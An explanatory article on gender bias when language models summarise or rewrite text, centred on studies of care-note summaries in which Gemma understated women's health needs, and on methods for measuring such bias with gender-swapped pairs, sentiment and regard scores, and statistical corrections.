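# Gender bias in AI summaries and rewrites, and what it does to women's perspectives

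## What a summary or rewrite can do to a woman's account

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text, using patterns from the writing it was trained on. People often use these models to shorten or reword documents written by others. Care services in the United States and Britain use them to summarize recordings of visits and long files of case notes because, as Rickman explains in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), a file can span decades and no practitioner has time to read all of it. A model shows gender bias in this work when it treats text by or about women differently from text by or about men and nothing in the text justifies the difference. This can affect the care a woman receives, since a social worker who reads only the summary will base decisions on it.

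### How a model writes a summary

To write a summary, the model receives a source text, such as a document, an interview or a set of comments, and an instruction called a prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the summary is complete. The choice is partly random, so the same source text can yield different summaries. For that reason, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had each model summarise every interview five times in *Whose Story Gets Told?*. No separate step lists the facts and ranks them unless a developer adds one. The model produces a rewrite in the same way, from a prompt that asks for the same content in other words.

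The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict a vast quantity of text, most of it from the web. Developers then tune the base model on sample answers, on pairs of answers in which raters preferred one, and often on tasks whose answers a computer can check. This later tuning, called post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant with a recognisable manner.

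Summarizing means choosing which facts to keep and how to word them. In Subbiah and colleagues' study, interviewees used about 3,000 words on average to describe the chapters of their lives, and a model reduced each account to about a paragraph. One man described early success at school and a later slide into addiction, which he connected with his family. The summary left out the early success and portrayed his entire life as revolving around addiction.

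### Three positions a woman can occupy

When a model condenses a social worker's note about a woman, it may leave out or understate her needs. She may never see the note or the summary.

A woman can be the author or speaker of the text that goes into the model, such as an email she wants polished, an interview or a speech. Her gender can matter even if nobody mentions it. *It's How You Ask* (2026) draws on a long line of research that finds average differences between women's and men's writing, including their work email, and it raises the possibility that a model responds to those differences. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes between two harms to speakers, going unheard and having their position misstated.

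A model can also write in a woman's place, either by drafting a letter in her name or by answering a survey under a persona prompt, an instruction to reply as a member of a named group, such as women. In the survey case, the model may have no woman's text to work from, and its answer risks resembling what outsiders suppose women think.

The positions overlap. A woman who tells an interviewer about her life is both the speaker and the person described.

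### The kinds of distortion

The following case note is invented.

> Mrs Hall, 84, has fallen twice this month and cannot climb her stairs. Her new tablets make her dizzy. A neighbour, a retired plumber, does her shopping. Her GP, Dr Shah, has promised that she will ring on Monday. Mrs Hall told me: "I'm not having strangers in to wash me. I'd sooner manage badly."

| Distortion | In the note | In a summary |
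|---|---|---|
| Omission | Her new tablets make her dizzy. | (nothing) |
| Softer wording | cannot climb her stairs | has some difficulty with the stairs |
| Gendering | a neighbour, a retired plumber, does her shopping | a neighbour shops for her when he can |
| Misgendering | Dr Shah has promised that she will ring | Dr Shah has promised that he will ring |
| Loss of voice | "I'd sooner manage badly." | Mrs Hall values her independence. |

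The omission is the most serious change here, since the tablets may explain the falls. Real summaries also leave out facts this important. Three psychology researchers read eight of Subbiah and colleagues' interviews in full and then judged the models' summaries of them. One woman had talked in depth about being molested as a child, and the summary did not mention it. A single omission like this is not evidence of gender bias, because the models also left out grave events in men's lives. Inclusion bias is a pattern across many texts in which summaries about women keep different facts or topics from summaries about men.

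Softer wording makes a problem seem less serious even when the facts stay the same. Summaries that word the same facts differently for women and for men show linguistic bias. Rickman found it in Gemma, a Google model, which described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Llama 3, a Meta model, showed no difference between the genders. A commentary, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, interprets the Gemma result as a machine version of an old medical habit of recasting women's physical complaints as emotional ones. This is only an interpretation, because Rickman's experiment measured the wording and could not show where it came from.

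*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines two pronoun errors. Gendering gives a person a gender that the source text did not state, and misgendering changes one that it did. In one example, a message mentioned a social worker without any pronoun, and the rewrite referred to "her presence" and a "nice lady". A rewrite can also gender the writer, as when a first-person complaint about a hunting warning became the story of a hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) makes the same distinction for transcript summaries, calling the errors a "gender assumption" and a "gender mistake".

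Voice is the wording and stance that mark a text as a particular person's own. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, gave 300 personal stories to three leading models and found that the rewrites had fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, a shift to what he calls a "more polished, less situated register". Register is the style of language, such as formal or informal. The meaning mostly survived, according to an automatic measure of similarity, but Mrs Hall's sentence suggests why such a measure can mislead. When she says "I'd sooner manage badly", she refuses help and also concedes that she would cope badly without it. The phrase "values her independence" keeps only the refusal.

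A model can also add material that isn't in the source. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) includes a summary that describes a businesswoman as her company's first female executive, though nothing in the article supports this.

### Proposed causes

One proposed cause is the prominence of men in the text models learn from. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, examined more than 630 billion words from the web and found that words such as "person" and "someone" appear in contexts more like those of words for men than those of words for women. Words for women were also more closely associated with stereotypically female traits than with stereotypically male ones, while words for men showed no such pattern. A model trained on this text might treat men as the default and use a narrower vocabulary for women. Guo,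 Guo and colleagues (2026), in the review *Bias in Large Language Models*, give the usual example of men dominating texts about leadership and science while women appear in texts about caregiving. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, could check the link directly because the training data for the model OLMo is public. In a sample of that data, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones, and the base model's output skewed further towards men than the data did. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models writing media content also skew male, at roughly the three-to-one ratio found in studies of film and television.

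Another possible cause is training that rewards the most likely wording. A base model learns to give high probability to usual phrases, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters then strengthen this tendency. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal marks for correctness, they found that raters tended to judge the answer to which a base model gave the higher probability as more helpful. By their derivation, tuning on such ratings raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one. For example, if two equally good wordings start at 60 and 40 per cent, squaring and rescaling gives 69 and 31. In a case note, the usual phrase would displace the particular one, and where the usual phrases about women differ from those about men, the summaries would differ too. That last step is conjecture, since *Verbalized Sampling* does not deal with gender.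 Training also does not always narrow the wording. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that tuning on sample answers can leave output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

The remaining suggestion is that tuning after pretraining teaches models a polished, positive manner, which they then apply to any text they summarize or rewrite. Van Nuenen tested three models from three companies, and all of them shifted all 13 of his stylistic measures in the same direction, whether the prompt asked for an improvement or only a rewrite. In Subbiah and colleagues' summaries, the most common themes were resilience, family and personal growth, and the psychologists complained that the models glossed over painful events. Subbiah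 and colleagues suggest that safety training may be why the account of abuse was missing. Both studies looked only at finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of pretraining. It is also unclear whether women would lose more from this manner, since in those interviews the models altered men's emotional expression more than women's.

All of these are hypotheses, and researchers have tested them unevenly, mostly on invented workers and their occupations and hardly at all on summaries. The closest look at the training stages complicates each of them. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer OLMo model from stage to stage. When a prompt left a worker's gender open, even the base model wrote about women more often than US employment figures would suggest, for nearly all of 84 occupations,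 which is hard to square with a simple male default. Post-training raised the odds of a female character further, to 2.3 times the base model's after the first stage and 3.1 times after the last. The sample answers used for tuning contained only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, too few to account for the shift. Tuning also made stories about men more varied in content, and did much less for stories about women. (The base model needed a differently phrased prompt, so some of the contrast with it may come from the prompt.)

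The results of Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, are also hard to explain by a cause common to all models. They asked ten recent models to imagine the child who wrote a phrase about, say, a doll or an action figure. Two models assigned boyish phrases to girls more readily than girlish phrases to boys, three did the reverse, and five showed no significant difference.

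Most published tests of summaries and rewrites used models older or smaller than those in use in December 2026. For example, Rickman's models date from 2019 and 2024, and Subbiah and colleagues could use only three small open models because their interviews were confidential.

### When a difference is a bias

Summaries can differ by gender without harming anyone. English grammar requires "she" in one and "he" in the other, so Steen and Markert treat a difference alone as a warning sign that need not involve harm. Sometimes gender is also relevant to the case. Rickman made swapped pairs, which are two versions of one source text that differ only in the gender of the person described. He first removed notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific parts of the body, such as a history of mastectomy. With the pronouns changed, those notes would no longer have described a comparable situation.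 The precaution is sound, but it excludes some of the records in which a woman's gender matters most.

Views also differ on whether a fair summary should correct a gender imbalance in its source. Steen and Markert found that 62 and 74 per cent of the gendered words in two standard collections of news articles were male. On one view, summaries of such articles should represent men and women equally. Steen and Markert reject this as unfaithful to the articles and ask only that a summariser not make the imbalance worse. Their standard suits a case file, where accuracy comes first, but it leaves women as scarce in the summary as they were in the source.

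Another weakness of equal treatment is that a summariser can meet that standard and still show readers less of the women in the articles. In one demonstration, Steen and Markert built a crude summariser that ignored gender and kept six sentences from an article about sport but one from an article about family. In one of the collections, words for women made up 14 per cent of the gendered words in sports articles and 49 per cent in family articles. By their definition the summariser is not itself biased, because the skew comes from the articles.

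Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness sometimes requires telling groups apart. For example, the American military draft applies only to men. They tested ten models and concluded that this ability is separate from other kinds of fairness, and that existing remedies for bias may weaken it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that models may well recognise a relevant difference but still fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone alike. It reports better answers when a model has to identify the difference before deciding.

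The same problem applies to summaries, although neither paper is about them. Suppose a model drops every remark about caring for relatives from both women's and men's accounts. If the women do more of the caring, they lose more of what they wanted to say. An experiment with swapped pairs would not detect this, because both versions of each text would lose the same remarks.

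## How gender bias in a summary or rewrite is measured

Swapped pairs put into practice a definition of fairness that researchers first wrote for automated decisions, such as setting an insurance price. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols:

> P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | A = a, X = x)

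P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". A is the protected attribute, here gender, and a is the person's actual gender. X is everything else on record about the person, and x is its actual value. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the system's output, such as a price, and y is any value it could take. a′ is another gender. For a woman, the left side is the probability of output y as she is, and the right side is the probability of y had she been, for example, a man. The system is fair to her if the two sides are equal for every y and every a′.

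Hiding a person's group from a system does not guarantee fair treatment. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also tend to drive red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so they pay more even though the insurer never looked at race. A summariser could similarly treat women differently because of details associated with being a woman, even in a note without pronouns.

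A swapped pair tests something narrower than the formula. To apply the formula in full, a researcher needs a causal model, a set of equations for what influences what, to recompute everything that gender would have changed. If Mrs Hall had been a man, she might have had a larger pension, or a wife at home to do the shopping. A swapped pair changes only the words that show her gender, so it tests "invariance to the string rather than a causal counterfactual", as Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors*. For summaries, the narrower test is arguably the right one, because a summary should report the life described in the note.

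The formula also needs adapting because the output is prose. Two insurance prices are either equal or not, but two summaries of the same note rarely match word for word. Rickman therefore compared features of the summaries, such as the number of words about health. In effect, Ŷ becomes the chosen feature. Two summaries can match on one feature and differ on another, so the result depends on which feature is chosen.

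### Making a swapped pair

The simplest method is to replace gendered words from a list, such as "he" with "she". A crude version also changes parts of words, so "manor" becomes "womanor". *FairFlow* (2024) notes that direct replacement also misses any gendered word that isn't on the list.

Steen and Markert used 683 news articles that already had reliable labels showing which names and pronouns referred to the same person. Their software followed rules to replace first names, pronouns and titles, making 20 versions of each article. In one set, half the people in each article were male and half female, so that men and women competed for space in the summary. In the other set, everyone in an article had the same gender. The software did not change words such as "chairman", but correcting these by hand in 100 articles made no significant difference to the results. Steen and Markert chose not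 to use articles written by a language model because these could contain the model's own biases.

*Matriarchy Classics* (Draelos, 2026) swaps the genders in whole novels and promises readers that no other word has changed. Draelos rejected chatbots for the swapping. In July 2026, Draelos gave ChatGPT the opening of *The Great Gatsby* and told it to swap only the gendered words. ChatGPT changed the sex of the narrator's dog but left the "Finnish woman" who makes his bed and cooks his breakfast as a woman. In other trials, chatbots renamed characters inconsistently or missed gendered clothing. Draelos argues that a program that picks words partly at random is a poor fit for a task with one right answer, and that biased training makes some of the right answers unlikely. The errors are also hard to find, because a comparison with the original shows them among thousands of correct changes.

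Draelos's own program splits a novel into words, spaces and punctuation marks and looks up each word in a table of more than 930 swaps. The table lists plurals and possessives separately, because adding an "s" by rule had produced "mans". The program changes each word only once, so "man" cannot become "woman" and then "man" again. Some swaps are restricted. Only a capitalised "Count" becomes "Countess", and "gown" becomes "coat" but "coat" stays as it is. "Her" can become "him" or "his", and "his" can become "her" or "hers", depending on the grammar of the sentence. The program uses a language model only to choose between these two options, then checks that the answer is one of them. A person chooses the characters' new names and proofreads the result.

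This method changes only the words in its table, so it misses any gendered word that the table lacks, as it did with "perfume". Draelos corrected about 15 of the 7,104 sentences in *Pride and Prejudice* and about 42 of the 3,407 in *Gatsby*. Some of that difference may be because Draelos read all of the swapped *Gatsby* but only long excerpts of the swapped *Pride and Prejudice*. Pregnancy has no male equivalent, so the swapped *Gatsby* includes the line "The next April David had his little boy".

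The case against using chatbots to swap gender rests on examples, and Draelos does not report how often they fail. *FairFlow* rated ChatGPT's swaps as good, though inefficient on a large scale. Case notes are also much shorter than novels and easier to check. Rickman had Llama 3 copy out each note, which corrected its spelling, and then swap the gender in the copy. Software counted the sentences in both versions and the words in each sentence, leaving out words such as "man" and "woman". Rickman discarded every pair whose counts differed, which left 617 pairs. Counts would miss a one-for-one change, such as "frail" to "weak", so a word-by-word comparison would be a useful addition.

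A model may react to a particular name rather than to the group it signals. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses two names for each group to separate these effects.

### What researchers compare

Word counts are the easiest measure to interpret because anyone can look up the words behind a difference. Rickman looked for inclusion bias by listing words for physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language, then comparing the totals for women and men. He looked for linguistic bias by comparing the counts of individual words. However, a total can hide differences that cancel out. BART, an older model, used "emotional" more for women and "anxious" more for men, but its totals for mental health were similar. Counts also ignore context, so "no longer anxious" counts as a use of "anxious". Rickman warns that they may miss subtler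 differences in framing and tone.

Counts are especially misleading without swapped pairs. Steen and Markert built a deliberately sexist summariser that favoured sentences with male words in articles about sport and sentences with female words in articles about family. They then measured how far the summaries departed from an even split between male and female words, with 0 meaning no departure. On one news collection, the sexist summariser scored 0.02, while one that picked sentences at random scored 0.15. The sexist one appeared fairer because it added women to the family summaries, and sports articles had few women to remove. Measuring against the articles' own split corrected the ranking, giving the sexist summariser 0.10 and the random one 0.02. But on this measure, a summariser that ignored gender and kept more sentences about sport scored 0.14, worse than the sexist one.

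Steen and Markert swapped the genders of people in articles so they could compare a person's odds of appearing in the summary as a woman with their odds as a man. To check that this measure would detect bias, they told a Llama 2 model to focus on the women in the text. The odds for women rose to 71 per cent above those for men.

Sentiment scores rate how positive or negative a text is, and regard scores rate how it makes a person or group look. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced regard in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* because the two can differ. Their example "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but shows high regard for XYZ. When people labelled short texts for both, the labels had a correlation of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect match) in descriptions of how others saw a person, but 0.70 in descriptions of jobs.

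Both scores can detect a general shift in tone across thousands of summaries, but they do not show what caused it or whom it helps. "Mrs Hall cannot climb her stairs" is a negative sentence that might get her a stairlift, so a more cheerful summary could do her more harm. The tools can also give conflicting results. In Rickman's data, regard and a sentiment classifier called SiEBERT had a correlation of only 0.09, and longer summaries scored as more positive on one and more negative on the other. Because some source texts are already grim, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) subtracts the negative-regard score of a reference text from that of the model's text.

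A similarity score measures how closely two texts match after each is converted into a list of numbers. Comparing a summary with its source gives a rough idea of how much content has survived, and lower scores for women would suggest that their accounts lose more. But the score is a poor measure of whether any one fact survived, since a summary that leaves out Mrs Hall's dizziness might score almost as well as one that includes it.

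Steen and Markert replaced names and pronouns in the summaries with neutral ones, then checked whether each summary was more similar to summaries of same-gender versions of the article than to summaries of other-gender versions. If gender has no effect, this will be true of about half the summaries. The method can reveal differences that nobody thought to list in advance, but someone still has to read the summaries to find out what the differences are and whether they matter.

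Another measure compares how often texts about men and women use agentic language, which presents a person as acting, deciding and achieving. Communal language presents a person as caring, helping and keeping up relationships. According to *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024), earlier researchers counted verbs from a list. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues used a trained classifier that labels each sentence as agentic or communal and was right about 92 per cent of the time on test sentences. A text's score is its share of agentic sentences, and the gender gap is the average score for texts about men minus the average for texts about women. For example, if the average is 0.60 for men (12 of 20 sentences) and 0.45 for women (9 of 20), the gap is 0.15.

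This measure can show that a model presents women as more passive even when the facts are the same. However, it puts every sentence into one of two classes, even sentences that fit neither, such as "Mrs Hall is 84". It also doesn't measure what work the person does, since a text can describe a nurse and an engineer in equally agentic terms. Hossain and colleagues were studying career advice, so they also recorded how often the suggested job was one where people of the person's gender held more than 60 per cent of posts.

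Human readers can notice things that no score measures, as the psychologists in Subbiah and colleagues' study did when a summary left out a woman's account of abuse. But reading is slow, so it usually covers few texts, and readers may have gender biases. To limit such bias, Sheng and colleagues replaced phrases such as "the woman" with "XYZ" before showing texts to their raters. Three people rated each text, and their agreement on regard was 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

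### Testing many words at once

Suppose that a word occurs 60 times in summaries about women and 40 times in equally long summaries about men. Without bias, each set would contain it about 50 times. The chi-square test squares each difference from the expected count, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results: (60 − 50)²/50 + (40 − 50)²/50 = 4.0. If the word were equally likely in both sets, chance would produce a value at least this large about 4.6 per cent of the time, a p-value of about 0.046. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, as it is here.

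The trouble is that researchers test every word in the summaries. Among 1,000 words with no bias at all, about 50 would pass by chance. Rickman dealt with this by using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5 per cent of the words that pass. It has four steps:

1. Sort the words by p-value, smallest first, and number them.
2. Give each word a limit, which is its number divided by the total number of words and multiplied by 0.05.
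3. Find the last word on the list whose p-value is no higher than its limit.
4. Treat that word and all the words before it as significant.

Here are the first five of 1,000 invented words. No word further down the list is within its limit.

| Number | p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | significant |
| 2 | 0.00008 | 0.00010 | significant |
| 3 | 0.00018 | 0.00015 | significant, because word 4 is within its limit |
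| 4 | 0.00019 | 0.00020 | significant |
| 5 | 0.00090 | 0.00025 | not significant |

The word with a p-value of 0.046 now fails by a wide margin. It could pass only if at least 900 of the 1,000 words had p-values of 0.05 or less.

Chi-square also treats each occurrence of a word as independent, although a single summary may repeat a word several times. Rickman therefore ran a second test, a regression that accounted for which note each count came from, and accepted a word only if it passed both tests. He acknowledges that these strict rules may reject some real differences.

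A difference that is not statistically significant can still matter to one person. BART used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that was not significant. But in one pair of summaries, only the woman's said that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". Rickman points out that even one such sentence could change what a care worker does.

### The noise floor

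The noise floor is how much a model's outputs differ when it is rerun on the same text. Without measuring it, researchers cannot tell how much of the difference within a swapped pair comes from gender. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it for models that make clinical decisions about invented patients. They ran 16 unchanged cases ten times each, and their main model's decisions differed in 8.7 per cent of comparisons between runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent.

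Random variation in a model's output can account for most of an apparent bias. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that assess call-centre staff. DeepSeek-R1 changed its assessment in 10.88 per cent of swapped cases, but also in 9.00 per cent of the baseline comparisons. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 5.41 and 1.33 per cent, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

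On the other hand, a result close to the floor does not prove a model is fair. Suppose a model mentions falls in 60 per cent of its summaries of a man's note and 50 per cent of its summaries of the same note about a woman. Two summaries of the man's note will differ on whether they mention the falls 48 per cent of the time, and two summaries of the woman's note will differ 50 per cent of the time, an average of 49 per cent. A summary of the man's note and a summary of the woman's note will differ 50 per cent of the time. The bias of ten percentage points adds only one point because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues show, the increase is the square of the bias (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

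They recommend looking at the direction of the disagreements. In this example, 30 of every 100 pairs would mention only the man's falls and 20 only the woman's, whereas an unbiased model would produce roughly equal numbers of each. This test can still miss a bias that favours women in some cases and men in others.

Reruns also miss part of the noise, because a gender swap changes the wording of a text and models can react to harmless changes in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answers to 14.9 per cent of medical questions, but that paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1 per cent. When they changed gender or writing style in a test of two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the noise from reruns, but only 2 of those 14 were still significant when compared with paraphrases that changed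 a similar share of the text.

Yang and colleagues' approach can still detect a real bias. When they changed a biography from male to female, a Qwen model favoured "nurse" more and "professor" less. They note that a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison too strict. Their most sensitive measures also need a fixed set of possible answers, so they don't work for summaries.

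Studies of summaries should at least rerun each version with the gender unchanged. A better comparison would also include a harmless change, such as a different name of the same gender. Steen and Markert's similarity method already does this, because the same-gender versions of each article use different names. Rickman ran each model at six summary lengths and used statistical tests to separate the effect of gender from chance. He found similar patterns in about 400 artificial case notes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* goes further by using the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, for both halves of each pair. It also reports the noise floor (the variation expected from chance) and the smallest effect it could have detected.

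### Bias in the measuring tools

A scoring tool can have a gender bias of its own. Before scoring any summaries, Rickman tried three tools on the swapped notes. One of them, a sentiment model based on DistilBERT, gave significantly different scores to notes that differed only in gender. He dropped it because its bias would have looked like bias in the summaries. The other two, Regard and SiEBERT, passed. His word lists carry a smaller risk of the same kind. Llama 3 and Gemma, two of the models he was testing, suggested the words, and he then edited the lists by hand.

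A language model used to grade another model's summaries can itself be biased. Steen and Markert had GPT-3.5 rate the relevance of their summaries and found almost no difference between women and men. For that reason, they also read the summaries that differed most by gender, and found that one model tended to point out when a woman was the first to hold a powerful post, as in the invented "first female executive".

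A tool can also treat women and men alike and still be unsuited to the text it scores. Sheng and colleagues trained their regard classifier on only 212 short texts, which older models had written as continuations of phrases such as "The woman worked as". Rickman would have preferred a sentiment tool trained on care records, but none was available. Building one would have meant deciding how positive or negative each illness and care need is.

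## Experiments that change only the gender in a document before it is summarised

Rickman tested four models on pairs of notes about older people's care that differed only in gender, and found gender bias in Gemma's summaries but not in Llama 3's. Experiments on news articles have mostly found small differences in whom the summaries mention, although the names that models invent are overwhelmingly male.

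### The London care notes

Social workers at one London council wrote the notes between 2010 and 2020, each briefly describing a person whose care needs they were assessing. Rickman started with records on 3,046 older people and kept the 2,030 notes of at least 200 words. He then removed duplicates, notes that would not make sense with the gender changed, and notes of more than 500 words, which were too long for his computer's graphics card. He also dropped pairs whose word counts did not match, which left 617 pairs. Of the original notes in these pairs, 361 were about women and 256 about men, and their average age was 82.5.

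Each model summarised both versions of every note six times, five times with a maximum length of between 50 and 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and once with no limit. With 617 notes and four models, that made 29,616 summaries, or 3,702 per model for each gender. Two of the models, Gemma and Llama 3, came out in 2024. Rickman used small versions of them, with seven and eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The other two, Meta's BART and Google's T5, date from 2019, and he included them as benchmarks because earlier research had found gender bias in both.

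The words on Rickman's four lists, including subjective ones such as "rude" and "excessive", were equally common in the male and female versions of the notes, so any difference in the summaries came from the models or chance. The table shows how much more often, in per cent, each model used the words for men than for women. A minus sign means the model used them more for women, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

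| Words about | Gemma | Llama 3 | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 4.7* | −0.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Mental health | 8.1* | −0.6 | 6.0 | −3.3 |
| Physical appearance | 9.9* | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Subjective language | 0.0 | −1.3 | 5.7* | 3.8 |

Gemma used physical-health words 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, and mental-health words 3,623 times for men and 3,351 times for women. Summaries about men averaged 4.07 physical-health words and summaries about women 3.89, a difference of about one word in every five or six summaries. This gap is modest, but it might come from a few women's summaries that omit something as important as a diagnosis, with most of the others unaffected.

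Llama 3 also picks its words partly at random, so its results give a rough idea of how much of this could be chance. Its totals for women and men never differed by more than 1.3 per cent, while Gemma's gaps in health words were several times larger.

### How Gemma worded the same needs

Rickman also compared individual words. After his corrections for chance, 34 words differed significantly by gender in Gemma's summaries, 21 in BART's, two in T5's and none in Llama 3's. These are some of Gemma's:

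| Word | Uses for men | Uses for women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| unable | 373 | 276 | 35% more for men |
| complex | 167 | 105 | 59% more for men |
| require | 1,845 | 1,498 | 23% more for men |
| disabled | 18 | 1 | |
| despite | 478 | 753 | 58% more for women |
| text | 2,726 | 5,042 | 85% more for women |

"Text" is on the list because Gemma more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man ("Mr Smith has care needs"). This difference might explain part of the gap in health words, because a summary limited to 50 tokens has less room for illnesses if it uses ten of them to describe the document. If so, the gap should be widest in the shortest summaries. Rickman tested whether the gender difference in tone depended on summary length and found no significant effect. The same test on the health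 words would be more informative.

Gemma was more direct about what men could and could not do, rather than simply presenting them as less capable. It used "able" 23 per cent more often for men, and also used "unable" more often for them. It used "ability" and "needs" more often for women. For example, it wrote that dementia affected a woman's ability to do certain things, but that a man was "unable" to do them.

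Here are four pairs of summaries by Gemma. In each row, the two source texts differed only in gender.

| About the man | About the woman |
|---|---|
| He lives alone and has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." |
| After a fall, the hospital treated him for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". | After a fall, she went to hospital and had "subsequent health complications". |
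| He had "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck". | The text describes her "current situation and her healthcare needs". |
| He is "a disabled individual". | She is "a wheelchair user". |

The first pair is probably the most worrying. A manager who read only the man's summary would learn that he has poor mobility and nobody coming in to help, while the woman's summary suggests that she is coping. In the second and third pairs, the woman's summary describes a serious illness or injury only in general terms. The last pair is different, since "wheelchair user" arguably gives a care worker more to go on than "disabled individual".

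These pairs illustrate the pattern, but the evidence for it comes from the counts. Rickman picked pairs that showed the pattern clearly, and two summaries of the same note can differ a great deal by chance.

### Omission or invention

The gap in health words could have arisen because Gemma left out women's illnesses or because it invented illnesses for men. To find out, Rickman checked each of the 29,616 summaries for any of 54 medical terms, such as "dementia", that did not appear in its source text. He found 18 invented terms across the four models in about 1.6 million checks, with 11 in summaries about women and seven in summaries about men.

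Even if Gemma had produced all 18, they could not explain a difference of 674 physical-health words. Invention was also slightly more common for women, so it does not explain why their summaries had fewer of these words. Rickman concludes that the difference arose mainly because Gemma left details out of the women's summaries.

This check covered diagnoses but not words of judgement such as "complex". In one pair, Gemma listed the same diagnoses for the man and the woman (type 2 diabetes, dementia and hypothyroidism) but called only the man's medical history "complex". If the note did not describe the history as complex, Gemma exaggerated the man's case and was accurate about the woman's. The check therefore supports the omission explanation well for illnesses, but the explanation is less certain for the wording around them.

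### Why the men's summaries were more negative

Gemma's summaries were more negative in tone for men than for women. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is positive, the summaries for women scored higher by an average of 0.042 on SiEBERT and 0.007 on Regard. Both differences were highly statistically significant, although the second was tiny.

The more positive tone of Gemma's summaries for women probably works against them, because a negative sentence may be the one that gets a person help, as with Mrs Hall's stairs. Someone who looked only at these scores might conclude instead that Gemma was biased against men.

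### The older models

With BART and T5, the summaries of the male and female versions more often differed in which facts they kept. In one pair, T5 described the man as "fine" and the woman as "dishevelled", with "dirty and scruffy" clothes. In another, the man was reluctant to let anyone put cream on a rash, while the woman "occasionally refuses care" and was "verbally and physically abusive". "Gardening" appeared 25 times in T5's summaries about men and never in those about women.

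These differences did not always make women's needs look smaller. When BART summarised a note about a person with dementia, poor sight and a history of falls, the man's summary went on to mention new friends and a love of singing, while the woman's went on to say that she needed help with all her basic care and might wander. If care depends on how serious a person's needs appear, the man would lose out here. But BART used "deteriorate" 77 times for men and 32 times for women, so neither gender always did worse in its summaries.

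### Weaknesses of the study

Llama 3 copied out the notes and swapped the gender in them, and it was also one of the models being tested. It was the model that did well, but it may have had an easier task than the others because it was summarising text it had written out itself.

The equal word counts in the two versions are some evidence that Llama 3 did not add its own bias to the notes. Swapping the gender could still have changed the notes in subtler ways, and the effect would not cancel out, because Llama 3 produced 361 of the male versions but only 256 of the female versions. Comparing the results for notes originally about women with those for notes originally about men would show whether this matters. A better fix would be to repeat the experiment with pairs made by a different method, such as a table of word swaps.

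Another weakness is that the statistical tests treat the six summaries of a note as separate pieces of evidence. If a model calls one man disabled in all six summaries, that counts as six uses. Gemma's 18 uses of "disabled" for men could therefore come from as few as three notes. This matters most for rare words and much less for "text", which appears thousands of times. Rickman reports that Gemma's tendency to describe women's needs less directly remains when any single word is removed from the results.

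Rickman removed notes about domestic violence and sex-specific conditions, so the experiment also cannot show how a model summarises them. He calls this an important question for policy and leaves it to future research.

The notes were also short, while a real care file can span decades. Rickman sees no compelling reason to expect different results from longer files. That may be too confident, because a model that cuts hundreds of pages to one must leave out far more, and each omission is another chance to treat women and men differently.

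Nobody used these summaries to decide anyone's care. Rickman expects such summaries to matter most when the reader does not know the person, for example when a manager decides how soon to send someone to visit. A visit would correct some of the first impression, but he thinks it would be optimistic to assume it corrects everything. His view is plausible but untested. An experiment could randomly give care managers either the man's or the woman's summary and compare how much care they recommend.

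### Google's reply and attempts to repeat the result

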